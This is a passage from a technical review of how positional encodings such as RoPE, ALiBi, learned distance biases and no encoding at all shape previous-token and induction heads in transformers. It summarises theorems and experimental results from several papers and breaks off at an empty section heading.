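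The threshold is low, since a head can pass it with 90% of its attention elsewhere. But a head that attended evenly to every position would average only about 0.001.

To measure how similar the queries of a head are, Cheng and colleagues stacked them into a matrix with one row per token and computed how much of its total squared size lies along a single direction. A share of 1 would mean that all the queries lie on one line. They also counted how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the total, and did the same for the keys. Averaged over the fixed-distance heads, the share was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both in every model. It was lower for heads in general. The strongest distance-1 head of each model gives an idea of the range:

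| Model and layer | Average weight on the preceding token | Queries: share (directions for 95%) | Keys: share (directions) | Residual stream: share (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, first layer | 0.904 | 0.888 (2) | 0.942 (2) | 0.343 (180) |
| Llama3-8B, first layer | 0.560 | 0.957 (1) | 0.860 (6) | 0.310 (191) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 22nd layer | 0.699 | 0.963 (1) | 0.712 (33) | 0.235 (360) |

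The last column shows that the tokens differ widely. The head's matrices also span more than one direction. In the Gemma head, the query matrix needs 122 directions to reach 95%. The near-constant vectors must therefore come from how the matrices and the residual stream interact.

In the first layer, where the residual stream still contains only token embeddings, Cheng and colleagues found two causes. First, the embeddings in Gemma and Llama3 lie roughly on a cone, so after the model rescales them, they all have about the same component along one axis, alongside the components that distinguish them. Second, the query and key matrices pick out that axis and shrink the rest. Across Gemma's vocabulary, the component that matters for the head in the table has a standard deviation of only 6.9% of its mean for queries and 6.2% for keys. For the Llama3 head, the figures are 20.1% and 24.8%. Along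 a random direction, they would be 953% in Gemma and 1,312% in Llama3.

Qwen2.5 reaches the same result through bias terms, learned constant vectors that it adds to every query and key. In its strongest first-layer head at distance 1, the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of 7, while the bias has a length of 467, so every token in the vocabulary has almost the same key. For queries, the token-dependent part has an average length of 6.4 and the bias has a length of 13.5.

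There is strong evidence that rotation produces most of the attention pattern in these heads, but weaker evidence that it produces all of it. In the Qwen2.5 head from the 22nd layer, more than a quarter of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction. Even small relative differences can matter, because the softmax responds to absolute differences between logits. In the first-layer Qwen2.5 head, a token-dependent part of the key with length 7 could move a logit by about 9 if it lined up with the query, but by less than 1 if it were unaligned. The heads keep their pattern on random tokens, which suggests that such alignments are not common.

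The explanation based on cones and biases also covers only the first layer. Of the 39 heads in Gemma-7B, 33 are in later layers, where the residual stream already contains the output of other heads. It isn't clear how these 33 heads get their near-constant vectors.

### What gradient descent has to find

Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce such a head together with the induction head that reads from it. In their task, each prompt is a list of inputs, each followed by its label, with one more input at the end. Inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ orthogonal vectors, and each label is the inner product of its input with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. A model can solve the task by induction. Each label position copies the input just before it, and the final input attends to the label position whose copy matches it.

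The proof rests on several assumptions about the model:

- Every embedding contains the same fixed vector, in dimensions of its own. This is the axis of the cone.
- The frequencies that rotate this vector have cosines that add up to something close to a pulse, high at distance zero and nearly flat at all other distances in the context.
- The frequencies that rotate the rest of the embedding are so low that they barely turn over the whole prompt.
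- The first layer's queries and keys read only the shared vector. Keys and values stay fixed, and training changes the query matrices, first in layer one and then in layer two.

Under these conditions, gradient descent produces a first-layer head that puts at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention on the preceding token at every position, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for prompts of length $N$. The number of gradient steps grows polynomially with $N$ and $K$. The second layer then learns to concentrate its attention on labels whose inputs match the final input.

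The pulse is a reasonable idealization, since Cheng and colleagues got a similar shape when they added up the cosines of the most active frequencies in the three trained models. The first and last assumptions simplify the problem more, because they give the head a constant query and key, which RoPE does not supply. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that the remaining step, shifting the peak from distance 0 to distance 1, is easy to learn. It doesn't explain why training creates cones and large biases.

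### High frequencies in trained models

If the table of leads is right, previous-token heads should depend on the fastest pairs. To test this, Cheng and colleagues divided the frequencies into a high, a medium and a low band. In each band in turn they stopped the rotation of an evenly spaced subset, about a tenth of all the frequencies, and measured the attention again. For the three heads above, the average weight on the preceding token changed as follows:

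| Model | All pairs rotating | Some high frequencies stopped | Some medium frequencies stopped | Some low frequencies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

This is close to what the formula predicts, but a few of Gemma's other heads do not fit. One in the 20th layer fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever band the experimenters disturbed. Three different interventions should not have identical effects if the frequencies work as described, so either this head uses another mechanism or the measurement was wrong.

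Barbero and colleagues had already found the same preference in Gemma-7B by another method. They measured the lengths of the query and key in each pair of dimensions, since the product of these lengths limits how much that pair of dimensions can add to the logit. On ten quotations from Shakespeare, most of the length was in the low frequencies in every layer. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the highest frequencies, one attending to the current token and the other to the preceding one. Allowing for different head numbering, they appear to be the strongest first-layer heads that Cheng and colleagues later found at distances 0 and 1.

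The ideal construction sets all queries equal and turns all keys one step ahead, so that each query lines up perfectly with the preceding key after rotation. Their logit then takes its largest possible value, the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d}$. In a short example, Gemma's previous-token head reached between 18% and 45% of that maximum, while the head for the current token, which does not need the extra step of rotation, reached 70% to 80%. Barbero and colleagues call the learned solution strikingly similar to their construction, which seems generous for the previous-token head. That head is still sharp, since its logit for the preceding token was always at least 10.6 above the one for the current token. A difference of 10.6 gives the preceding token about 40,000 times the weight.

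Another Gemma head uses both high and low frequencies. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that opens the text. The attention logit is about 7 for an apostrophe one place back, about 2 for the opening token, and between 0 and −12 for the rest. The high frequencies distinguish the previous token from those at other distances. A low-frequency pair of dimensions, which rotates by only about 1.6 radians over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens, separates the opening token from all others. RoPE can therefore support heads that attend to specific content at a specific distance.

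How much does a model lose without RoPE? Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters from scratch, for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. One set learned from Wikipedia and another from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
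| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE on the fastest quarter of pairs only | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| RoPE on all but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| RoPE on all but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE on all pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |

Using only the fastest quarter of RoPE's rotations closes about five sixths of the gap between NoPE and full RoPE on Wikipedia, and two thirds on FlanV2. This is consistent with the idea that much of RoPE's benefit comes from heads that use position to attend to nearby tokens.

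The third row is harder to reconcile with it. Without the fastest quarter, no pair turns by more than about 0.1 radians per token, so a previous-token head would need roughly a hundred times the amplitude for the same lead, yet perplexity hardly changes. Perhaps these models reach such amplitudes, or they identify the previous token in some other way, such as from the causal mask. Nobody seems to have looked for previous-token heads in them. For now, the safer conclusion is that trained heads use the high frequencies when they have them, but a model may not need them.

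Barbero and colleagues give a formal version of the earlier argument about two copies of "the". They use a repeated token to prove that a head with no positional encoding cannot be a previous-token head on its own, though they note that several layers together may be able to do more.

### ALiBi's preference for the current token

ALiBi's penalty of $m\Delta$ is zero for the current token, so the preceding token always starts at a disadvantage of $m$. If the content scores are all equal and the context is long, the attention weight at distance $\Delta$ is

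$$\alpha_\Delta = (1 - e^{-m})\,e^{-m\Delta}$$

With a slope of 0.5, the current token gets about 0.39 of the attention, the preceding token 0.24 and the one before that 0.14. Changing the slope barely increases the preceding token's share, because a gentler slope spreads attention over more tokens and a steeper one concentrates it on the current token. That share is $r(1-r)$, where $r = e^{-m}$ and $m$ is the slope, so it can never exceed one quarter.

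To move the peak to distance 1, the content scores have to make up the difference. The preceding token must score higher than the current one by more than $m$:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_{i-1}}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{q_i \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} > m$$

In the first layer, the head's input contains only the tokens' identities. The head can satisfy the inequality by learning to give every token a low score against itself. If that score is low enough to exclude the current token, the weights shift back one position, so the preceding token gets 0.39, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.14.

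This solution fails on doubled words such as "had had", where the preceding token is identical to the current one and so gets the same low score. It also doesn't separate distance 1 from distance 2. Any two tokens can occur in either order, so the head can only use the slope, not content, to favor the nearer one. With a slope of 0.5, the steepest in the original scheme for eight heads, the preceding token gets 1.65 times the weight of the one before it. A first-layer ALiBi head should therefore be a rather blurred previous-token head at best.

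A blurred head may be good enough for induction. In the sequence A B C, an ALiBi head with slope 0.5 and equal content scores leaves at B a mixture containing 0.39 of B, 0.24 of A and smaller amounts of earlier tokens. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, a later head that searches these mixtures for A would find the strongest match at A itself, with 0.39, and would copy the wrong token. But each position's own embedding is also in the residual stream, so the later head's key matrix can subtract 0.39 of it. The match with A is then 0 at A, 0.24 at B and 0.14 at C. B is now the best match, and multiplying the scores by about 50 gives it 100 times the attention weight of C. ALiBi thus allows an induction circuit without a sharp previous-token head, though it needs larger weights in the second layer.

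### Induction heads from a modified penalty

*How Transformers Get Rich* avoids the problem by changing the penalty. Its version is

$$-p\,(\Delta - 1) \quad \text{for } \Delta \ge 1$$

and it masks the current token completely. The smallest penalty is then at distance 1 by construction. The slope $p$ is also a parameter that training can change, whereas the designer fixes it in ordinary ALiBi. The results are often described as results about ALiBi, but on these two points they concern a more convenient relative of it.

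Because of this penalty, the first layer of the paper's construction needs no queries or keys. For a long context, the preceding token receives $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention, which is 0.39 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.993 for $p = 5$. The paper proves that the whole model approximates an ideal induction head with an error of at most a constant times $e^{-p}$, a bound that does not depend on sequence length.

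A steady penalty has the advantage that extra context takes almost no attention away from the preceding token, because the weights at greater distances form a geometric series with a finite sum. RoPE's sum of cosines does not die away steadily with distance. A RoPE head gives each distance the same logit at every position, but a longer context adds more tokens to the softmax denominator, so the preceding token's share shrinks. One of Qwen2.5's first-layer heads, which attends at distances 1 and 2, also gives an average of 0.003 of its attention to the token 937 places back, about 15 times an even share. Such distant peaks could occur where the cosines nearly align.

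In the paper's analysis of training, the model has to learn both to output the token two places before the current one and to act as an induction head. Training first adjusts only the first layer's slope, which grows without limit, so that layer's head gets closer and closer to attending only to the preceding token. The second layer then learns in a separate stage.

The results were less clear in a small test on real text. The experimenters used this penalty in a two-layer model with two heads per layer, and trained both layers together on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. As the theory predicts, the slopes changed first and the query and key matrices later. But the combined norm of all the slopes reached only about 0.5. If the penalty acted alone, a slope of that size would give the preceding token at most 0.4 of the attention, so content must have contributed to any sharper head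 in this model.

Several heads with this kind of penalty can together pick out tokens at other distances. Each head weights nearer tokens more, but the outputs of two heads can enter the residual stream with opposite signs. Subtracting $e^{-2(\Delta-1)}$ from $e^{-(\Delta-1)}$ leaves 0 at distance 1, 0.23 at distance 2 and 0.12 at distance 3, so the difference carries mostly the token two places back. *How Transformers Get Rich* proves that enough such heads can isolate each of the last few tokens, which lets an induction head match on several preceding tokens instead of one. When the task required an induction head that matches on three tokens, a model with eight heads and eight dimensions learned it, and a model with two heads and two dimensions failed. The sequences had only ten binary tokens, so the experiment checks the construction more than it tests language models.

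### A separate bias for each distance

The limits of ALiBi come from the straight line, not from the use of biases. Another family of encodings also adds a number to each logit according to distance, but lets training choose the number:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j}$$

The language model T5 uses learned biases of this general kind. If each short distance has its own bias, the kernel can peak at any of them. A previous-token head needs only one large value, $b_1$. With $b_1 = 10$, all other biases at zero and equal content scores, the preceding token gets 96% of the attention at position 1,000. This single number works for every position, whereas the lookup table for absolute vectors needs an equally strong association for each one. The bias is already a positional term, so the head doesn't have to produce constant queries and keys to create one, as it does with RoPE.

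In theory, this is the easiest distance-based way to form a previous-token head. *How Transformers Get Rich* notes that its results extend to T5's biases and similar schemes, but that extending them to RoPE may be difficult.

### Distance and the second head

Encoding distance at every layer makes matching harder for the induction head, which has to recognize an earlier A wherever it is. With RoPE, a perfect match between query and key contributes $A_\ell\cos(\theta_\ell\Delta)$ in each pair. In the fastest pair, this is positive at some distances and negative at others, so the pair is useless for matching content. In a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the cosine is still 0.995 after 1,000 tokens. The induction head therefore needs the slow pairs, while the previous-token head needs the fast ones. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma-7B prefers low frequencies because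 they let a head match content with little interference from distance. Their small gain on Wikipedia from leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated is consistent with this.

ALiBi imposes a similar division through its slopes. Heads with steep slopes can attend to the preceding token, and heads with shallow slopes, which penalize distance only lightly, can search for matches. In a RoPE model any head can serve either purpose, whereas in ALiBi the designer chooses in advance which heads suit each one.

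The penalty can also help the second head, because it favors the latest occurrence of A when different tokens have followed A. If two occurrences are 100 tokens apart, a slope of 1/256 gives the later one about 1.5 times as much weight as the earlier one, and a slope of 1/16 gives it about 500 times as much.

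## The case that the causal mask is enough: position without any encoding

Absolute vectors, RoPE and ALiBi all give a head direct information about position. The third view is that a causal transformer doesn't need this information because it can infer token order from the causal mask. Language models with no positional encoding perform almost as well as models with absolute vectors, but it is less clear whether they contain sharp previous-token heads.

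### Language models trained without encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal language models from scratch with three encodings and with none. Their main models had 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, and read sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text. A second set had 247 million parameters and read sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on held-out text was as follows:

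| Encoding | WikiText-103 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

On the Pile, NoPE's perplexity is only 0.05 worse than that of learned vectors, or about 0.004 nats per token. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning improved by at least 0.25 nats when induction heads formed. A NoPE model that couldn't do induction at all should be much further behind, so some part of this one probably performs induction. This is perhaps the best argument for the third view, although it is indirect.

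The gap on WikiText-103 is wider, but Press and colleagues had seen differences of up to 0.9 there when they trained the same sinusoidal model with only the random seed changed.

NoPE does less well against ALiBi. The gap on the Pile is 0.105 nats at 125 million parameters and 0.046 nats at 1.3 billion. It widens with sequence length, from 0.022 nats at 256 tokens to 0.065 at 2,048. Haviv and colleagues cite a separate comparison with the same ranking, in which NoPE averaged 41.2% over 27 tasks, learned vectors 41.7% and ALiBi 43.7%.

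Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, included RoPE in a similar comparison. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mostly of source code, where order matters a great deal. On files of 1,250 to 1,500 tokens, with the full training context of 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 2.56 with RoPE, 2.62 with no encoding (NoPE) and 2.68 with ALiBi. With only 512 tokens of context, it was 3.04 with RoPE, 3.08 with ALiBi and 3.12 with NoPE. These differences are small and don't suggest that the NoPE model lacks some basic ability.

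Removing positional encoding does much more harm to models without a causal mask. Haviv and colleagues also trained models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so every token can attend to every other. Their perplexity was about 4 with any of the three encodings and 147 without one.

*Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) uses the sums 123+456= and 321+546= to illustrate the symmetry that a causal mask breaks. Both contain the same characters and end with the equals sign, so a model with neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask must predict the same next character for both, although the answers differ. With the mask, a six-layer model without positional encoding (NoPE) got 99.59% of three-digit additions right on average, compared with 100% for learned position vectors.

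### How the mask reveals position

With only the mask, it takes two layers to break this symmetry at the equals sign. In the first layer, the equals sign attends to the same set of embeddings in both sums, so its output is the same. Outputs at other positions differ, because the 3 can attend to 1, 2 and itself in 123+456=, but only to itself in 321+546=. The second layer reads these outputs, so it can distinguish the two sums.

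Haviv and colleagues conjectured that models exploit this by counting. The number of tokens a position can attend to equals its absolute position, so a model that can estimate this number has a substitute for position vectors. Three later papers proposed signals that could carry the count.

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer can recover the exact position if each sequence begins with a special start token. Their construction has four steps:

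1. Every token's embedding has a 1 in one dimension. The start token also has a 1 in a second dimension, where all other tokens have a 0.
2. The keys read only the first dimension, so they are all identical. The head at position $t$ then gives each of the $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$.
3. The values read only the second dimension, so the weighted average is $1/t$.
4. The feed-forward part of the layer converts $1/t$ into $t$.

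From the second layer on, heads can use these positions to compute distances. If the query at position $t$ contains $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$, their dot product is

$$1 \cdot i + (-t) \cdot 1 = -(t - i)$$

This is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1. The feed-forward part can also write other functions of $t$, so later heads can have other kernels.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention of trained NoPE models with that of models using each encoding, on a task that translates commands such as "jump twice and run left" into sequences of actions. For each layer, they measured the difference in attention between the most similar pair of heads, one from each model. NoPE was closest to T5's learned distance biases and furthest from RoPE and absolute vectors. This suggests that at least some NoPE heads attend by distance. It doesn't show that they compute $1/t$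 first, and comparing only the best-matched pair in each layer gives little evidence about the other heads.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found a signal that needs neither a start token nor any training. In a newly initialized model, queries and keys are so small that all logits are close to zero. With the usual settings for a model of width 768, their standard deviation is about 0.09. Attention is therefore nearly uniform, and the output at position $t$ is roughly an average of $t$ unrelated vectors. The more vectors go into such an average, the smaller it gets. If the initial weights and embeddings have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model has width $D$, each entry of the output has variance

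$$\frac{D^2 \sigma^4}{t}$$

For $D = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, this is $0.094/t$.

This signal survives layer normalization, which rescales every vector to the same size but doesn't change the share of the variance that comes from each component. The residual stream also contains the token's own embedding, whose variance is 0.0004 at every position, so the embedding's share of the total variance is about $t/(t+236)$. That share is 30% at position 100 and 81% at position 1,000.

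Chi and colleagues tested the idea by feeding random vectors to a random, frozen model and training a small network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from the model's output. The probe recovered positional information, and it did better when the model had more layers. The account also predicts that late positions are harder to tell apart, because $1/t$ flattens out. Haviv and colleagues had already found that probes on trained models became less accurate further into the sequence. When Chi and colleagues examined a model trained on real text, the lowest layer still had nearly uniform attention and shrinking variance, but higher layers did not follow the theory.

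Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed a third signal, the similarity of nearby vectors. Position 10 averages over nearly the same tokens as position 9, but position 1 sees only one of them. If attention is uniform and the value vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s < t$, is

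$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}$$

The output at position 10 then has a similarity of 0.95 with the output at position 9, 0.89 with position 8 and 0.32 with position 1. Similarity therefore falls as the distance to the earlier token grows.

To measure the effect, Zuo and colleagues took pairs of earlier positions and measured how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. Chance would give a score of 0.5. In untrained six-layer models, the score was at least 0.97 after every layer. After training on four tasks, including addition and reversing strings of digits, it was between 0.76 and 0.99. When they made the standard deviation of the initial weights ten times larger than usual, the score for untrained models fell to between 0.55 and 0.73, presumably because attention was no longer close to uniform.

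### Where the accounts conflict

All three signals come from nearly uniform attention, so a model can have them all at once, but they depend on different properties of the text. The start-token signal works even if every later token is the same. The variance and similarity signals require tokens that differ, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) proved that a NoPE model has no positional information on a sequence of identical tokens with nothing to mark the start, because every head attends uniformly and the output is the same at every position.

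Zuo and colleagues measured how reliably variance and similarity each rank positions in trained models. After the first layer, variance scored between 0.93 and 0.98, mostly better than similarity, which scored between 0.80 and 0.95. After the last layer, variance scored between 0.43 and 0.85, and similarity between 0.76 and 0.85. This fits Chi and colleagues' observation that only the lowest layer of a trained model follows their theory.

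In a second test, a probe predicted a token's position from the variance of its vector, the whole vector, or the vector's similarity to the one at the last position. Similarity worked best in almost every layer. It is also the most relevant to attention because, like an attention logit, it compares two positions.

The two papers differ on untrained models. Chi and colleagues could recover absolute position from the vectors of a random model. A probe by Zuo and colleagues did poorly on whole vectors from such models, and they concluded that no fixed code for absolute position exists before training. The design of the probes may explain the difference. Zuo and colleagues trained their probe on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4, so a code that depended on the tokens would have failed their test. They also concede that neither variance nor similarity predicts position well enough to explain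 perfect performance on tasks where order matters.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask only gives early tokens more influence and does not imitate a positional encoding. Suppose that each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the output at the last position. After two layers, their shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, in order, because the first token also contributes through the other two. They proved that, as long as the weights stay bounded, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

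That bias contains some information about order, but it favours the first token, which is the wrong one for a previous-token head. But the theorem covers only attention layers. It leaves out residual connections, which preserve each token's own content, and the feed-forward part that turns $1/t$ into $t$, so it doesn't rule out the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues.

### Attending exactly one step back

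A previous-token head must distinguish adjacent positions, so a rough sense of position is not enough. The start-token signal differs by $1/9 - 1/10$, or about 0.011, between positions 9 and 10, but by only about one millionth between positions 999 and 1,000.

To give one token 100 times the weight of another, a head needs logits that differ by 4.6. If its logit is the signal multiplied by some factor, the factor has to make up for the small differences:

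| Position $t$ | Difference in $1/t$ between neighbours | Factor needed | Difference in similarity between one and two places back | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 410 | 0.054 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 46,000 | 0.005 | 910 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 4,600,000 | 0.0005 | 9,200 |

The difference in $1/t$ shrinks as $1/t^2$, while the difference in similarity shrinks only as $1/t$. Late in the context, comparing averages is therefore much easier for a head than comparing values of $1/t$. But the similarity figures assume that all tokens are orthogonal. Real text repeats common words, and the resulting noise could easily exceed 0.0005.

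Numerical precision also limits what a large factor can achieve. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses transformers whose attention logits are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. With such rounding and a fixed factor, a head that reads $1/t$ directly can't separate neighbours beyond a certain position. A similar problem occurs on real hardware. The bfloat16 number format, common in training, has eight significant binary digits, so around position 1,000, seven or eight neighbouring values of $1/t$ round to the same number.

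Alternatively, the feed-forward part can convert $1/t$ into $t$, so that neighbours differ by 1 everywhere and a factor of 4.6 is enough at every position. But its output must then change by 1 at position 1,000 when its input changes by a millionth. Precision is still a problem too, because bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number around 1,000. The conversion must also work at every position the model meets, and the difficulty of doing so may be one reason for a result in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), which reports that the perplexity of a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model rises beyond its training length.

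The kernel must also peak at the right distance. A logit of $-(t-i)$ favours the current token, just as ALiBi does, and so does similarity, since every vector is most similar to itself. Suppose instead that the feed-forward part writes both $i$ and $i^2$ at each position. With a query of $(2(t-1), -1)$ and a key of $(i, i^2)$, the logit is

$$2(t-1)\,i - i^2 = (t-1)^2 - (\Delta - 1)^2$$

where $\Delta = t - i$ is the distance. The first term is the same for every key, so the softmax ignores it. What remains peaks at distance 1, with a lead of 1 over the tokens on either side, at every position. The cost is again precision, because $i^2$ reaches a million at position 1,000.

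The feed-forward part could also write sines and cosines of $t$. A later head could then find the previous position by applying a rotation, as it can with sinusoidal vectors. These values stay small, and neighbouring positions remain well separated. But at a frequency of 1 radian per token, a sine wave completes about 159 cycles over 1,000 positions, and the network would have to produce all of them from an input that barely changes over the last few hundred positions.

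A NoPE model can therefore, in principle, have the same previous-token head as a model with absolute position vectors, though one layer later. The causal mask provides enough information for this head, but in a form that is hard to use beyond about the first hundred tokens.

### An induction circuit in three layers

Wang and Sato built a complete induction circuit without positional encoding. Its first layer uses Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction to write each token's position into the residual stream.

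The second layer contains the previous-token head. Its query is the same everywhere, and the logit for the key at position $i$ is

$$s_{ti} = C\,i$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The logit grows with the position of the key, so the head prefers the latest token it can see. Wang and Sato assume a strict causal mask, which hides the current token as well as later ones. The latest visible token is then the preceding one. The head therefore attends exactly as one with the modified ALiBi penalty in *How Transformers Get Rich* does, with $C$ as the slope, and a large $C$ makes it sharp.

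The third layer contains an ordinary induction head.

Wang and Sato's construction needs the strict mask. An ordinary causal mask leaves the current token visible, so the head in the second layer would attend to its own position. The quadratic kernel above would fix this because it peaks at distance 1 with either mask. The construction therefore extends to ordinary transformers, but with a more complicated code for position.

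Without a positional encoding, the induction circuit needs an extra layer because a first-layer head gives two copies of the same token the same attention score. The first layer has to derive a positional signal from the causal mask before a second-layer head can attend by position, and the induction head has to come after that. With absolute position vectors or RoPE, the previous-token head can be in the first layer.

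The proof shows that three layers are enough, but it doesn't rule out two. A cruder circuit without a previous-token head needs only two layers. Suppose the first layer attends uniformly, so that position $j$ receives a mixture containing $1/j$ of each token so far. If A has occurred once, at position $a$, its share of the mixture is zero before $a$ and $1/j$ from $a$ onward. A second-layer induction head that scores positions by A's share, but gives a low score to positions where the token is A, attends most to position $a + 1$, where B is.

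This works tolerably well near the start of a sequence. If A is at position 9, its share is 0.100 at B and 0.091 at the next token. Later in the sequence, the difference between neighboring positions shrinks as quickly as the difference between successive values of $1/t$. The second layer in *Birth of a Transformer* starts learning from the same even blend, but a first layer without a positional encoding can't later concentrate that blend on the preceding token.

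An extra layer matters much more in a two-layer model than in a 24-layer one, where it makes little difference. Haviv and colleagues trained probes to predict token position from each layer of their largest models. For the NoPE model, the probes started at chance but found clear positional information within four layers. By the middle of the network, they predicted position about as well as they did for the model with learned position vectors. If NoPE models have previous-token heads, those heads should therefore be in the second layer at the earliest, and perhaps several layers higher.

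### Nearly uniform attention at the start of training

A circuit that a model can represent may still be hard to learn. Gelberg and colleagues studied how quickly heads without an encoding can develop a preference for certain positions. They measure this preference by

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence, $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights and $c_{ij}$ describes the pattern of interest. For each $i$, the numbers $c_{ij}$ must add up to zero. For a previous-token head, $c_{ij}$ can be 1 for the preceding token and $-1/(i-1)$ for each of the others. Uniform attention then scores 0, and a perfect previous-token head scores almost 1.

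Their theorem concerns sequences whose token embeddings are initially close together. At each layer, they compare every vector with the averages over the tokens up to its own or any later position, and take the largest distance. Suppose that this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for the embeddings, and that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Then, with high probability over the random initial weights, three quantities are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$:

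- the corresponding distance in every later layer
- the positional preference $A^c$ of the heads
- the gradient of $A^c$ with respect to the query and key matrices

The constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on the length of the sequence.

Without positional encoding, nearly uniform attention persists from layer to layer. Similar vectors produce nearly equal logits, which produce nearly uniform attention. Uniform averaging can't push the vectors further apart, so the next layer also receives similar vectors. RoPE breaks this cycle because it rotates even identical queries and keys by different angles at different positions. Gelberg and colleagues proved that a RoPE head can have both a positional preference and a gradient to strengthen it, even if all tokens are the same.

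They also measured the gradients in newly initialized models. The gradient towards previous-token attention was smaller with NoPE than with RoPE in every layer. The gap was larger in deeper layers, which is a disadvantage for NoPE because its previous-token heads can't be in the first layer. When they trained both kinds of model on 16 billion tokens of web text, the NoPE model had the higher loss throughout.

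The theorem implies a delay rather than a permanent obstacle, because it describes the model at initialization and its bound loosens as training makes the embeddings more different. Even at initialization, the theorem may not fit every model. In the models that Chi and colleagues analysed, layer normalization rescales the embeddings to unit variance before the first attention layer, so small initial embeddings don't stay small. Attention in these models is still nearly uniform at initialization, but that is because the query and key matrices are small. The measured gradients are therefore better evidence of slow learning than the theorem alone.

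This result is also in tension with the three accounts of how the mask reveals position. All three signals come from nearly uniform attention, but a previous-token head must concentrate its attention on one token. A NoPE model therefore needs some heads to keep averaging evenly while others learn to attend sharply. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that explicit encodings matter mainly during training, and they then remove RoPE from models already trained with it.

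### Decoding position and finding the previous token

Most of the evidence for the third view shows that a NoPE model contains position information, but not that its heads use it to find the previous token. A probe is a separately trained network, so it may extract information that no attention head uses. An average error of a few tokens is also good for a probe, but too large for a previous-token head, which has to attend to the token exactly one position back.

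Haviv and colleagues tried to show that their model uses order. They picked a token at random, shuffled the tokens before it and measured the loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, slightly worse than the 10.8 or so of a uniform guess. But the shuffle seems to have included the last token before the target, which every language model relies on heavily. Even a model that predicted each token from the one before it alone, with no information about position, would do much worse after the shuffle. A better test would keep the last token in place and shuffle only the rest.

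Tasks such as addition and reversal are more convincing, because a model must know the exact order of the digits to solve them. Zuo and colleagues trained NoPE models that reversed strings of up to 16 digits with more than 90% accuracy. But the inputs in that task have at most 22 tokens, and neighbouring values of $1/t$ still differ by at least 0.002 over that range. The result is therefore little evidence that a model could distinguish neighbouring positions around position 1,000.

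Zuo and Guerzhoy found a sign that NoPE models are more fragile. When they removed the residual connections around the fourth of six layers, accuracy on addition fell to 69% without an encoding but stayed at 99.75% with learned vectors. One explanation is that the residual stream has to preserve a positional signal that the NoPE model can't easily recover. They looked for definitive evidence of this but found none.

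Of these results, only Gelberg and colleagues' gradient measurements specifically concern attention to the previous token, and they come from untrained models. A direct test would be to look for previous-token heads in a trained NoPE model, remove the positional signal from their inputs, and check whether they still attend to the previous token. Haviv and colleagues released their 1.3-billion-parameter models, so this would not require training a new model.

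## Which encoding forms the circuit soonest and with the least varied data

If absolute vectors make the previous-token head easiest to learn, models that have them should form the induction circuit sooner or from less varied data. On a small artificial induction task, they do learn with less varied data. Models with RoPE learn faster on some other tasks, but those tasks don't require a previous-token head. Direct measurements of speed are rare. In toy runs by Li, which the next section describes, the circuit formed at about 600 steps with absolute vectors and 940 with RoPE.

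### Four encodings on one induction task

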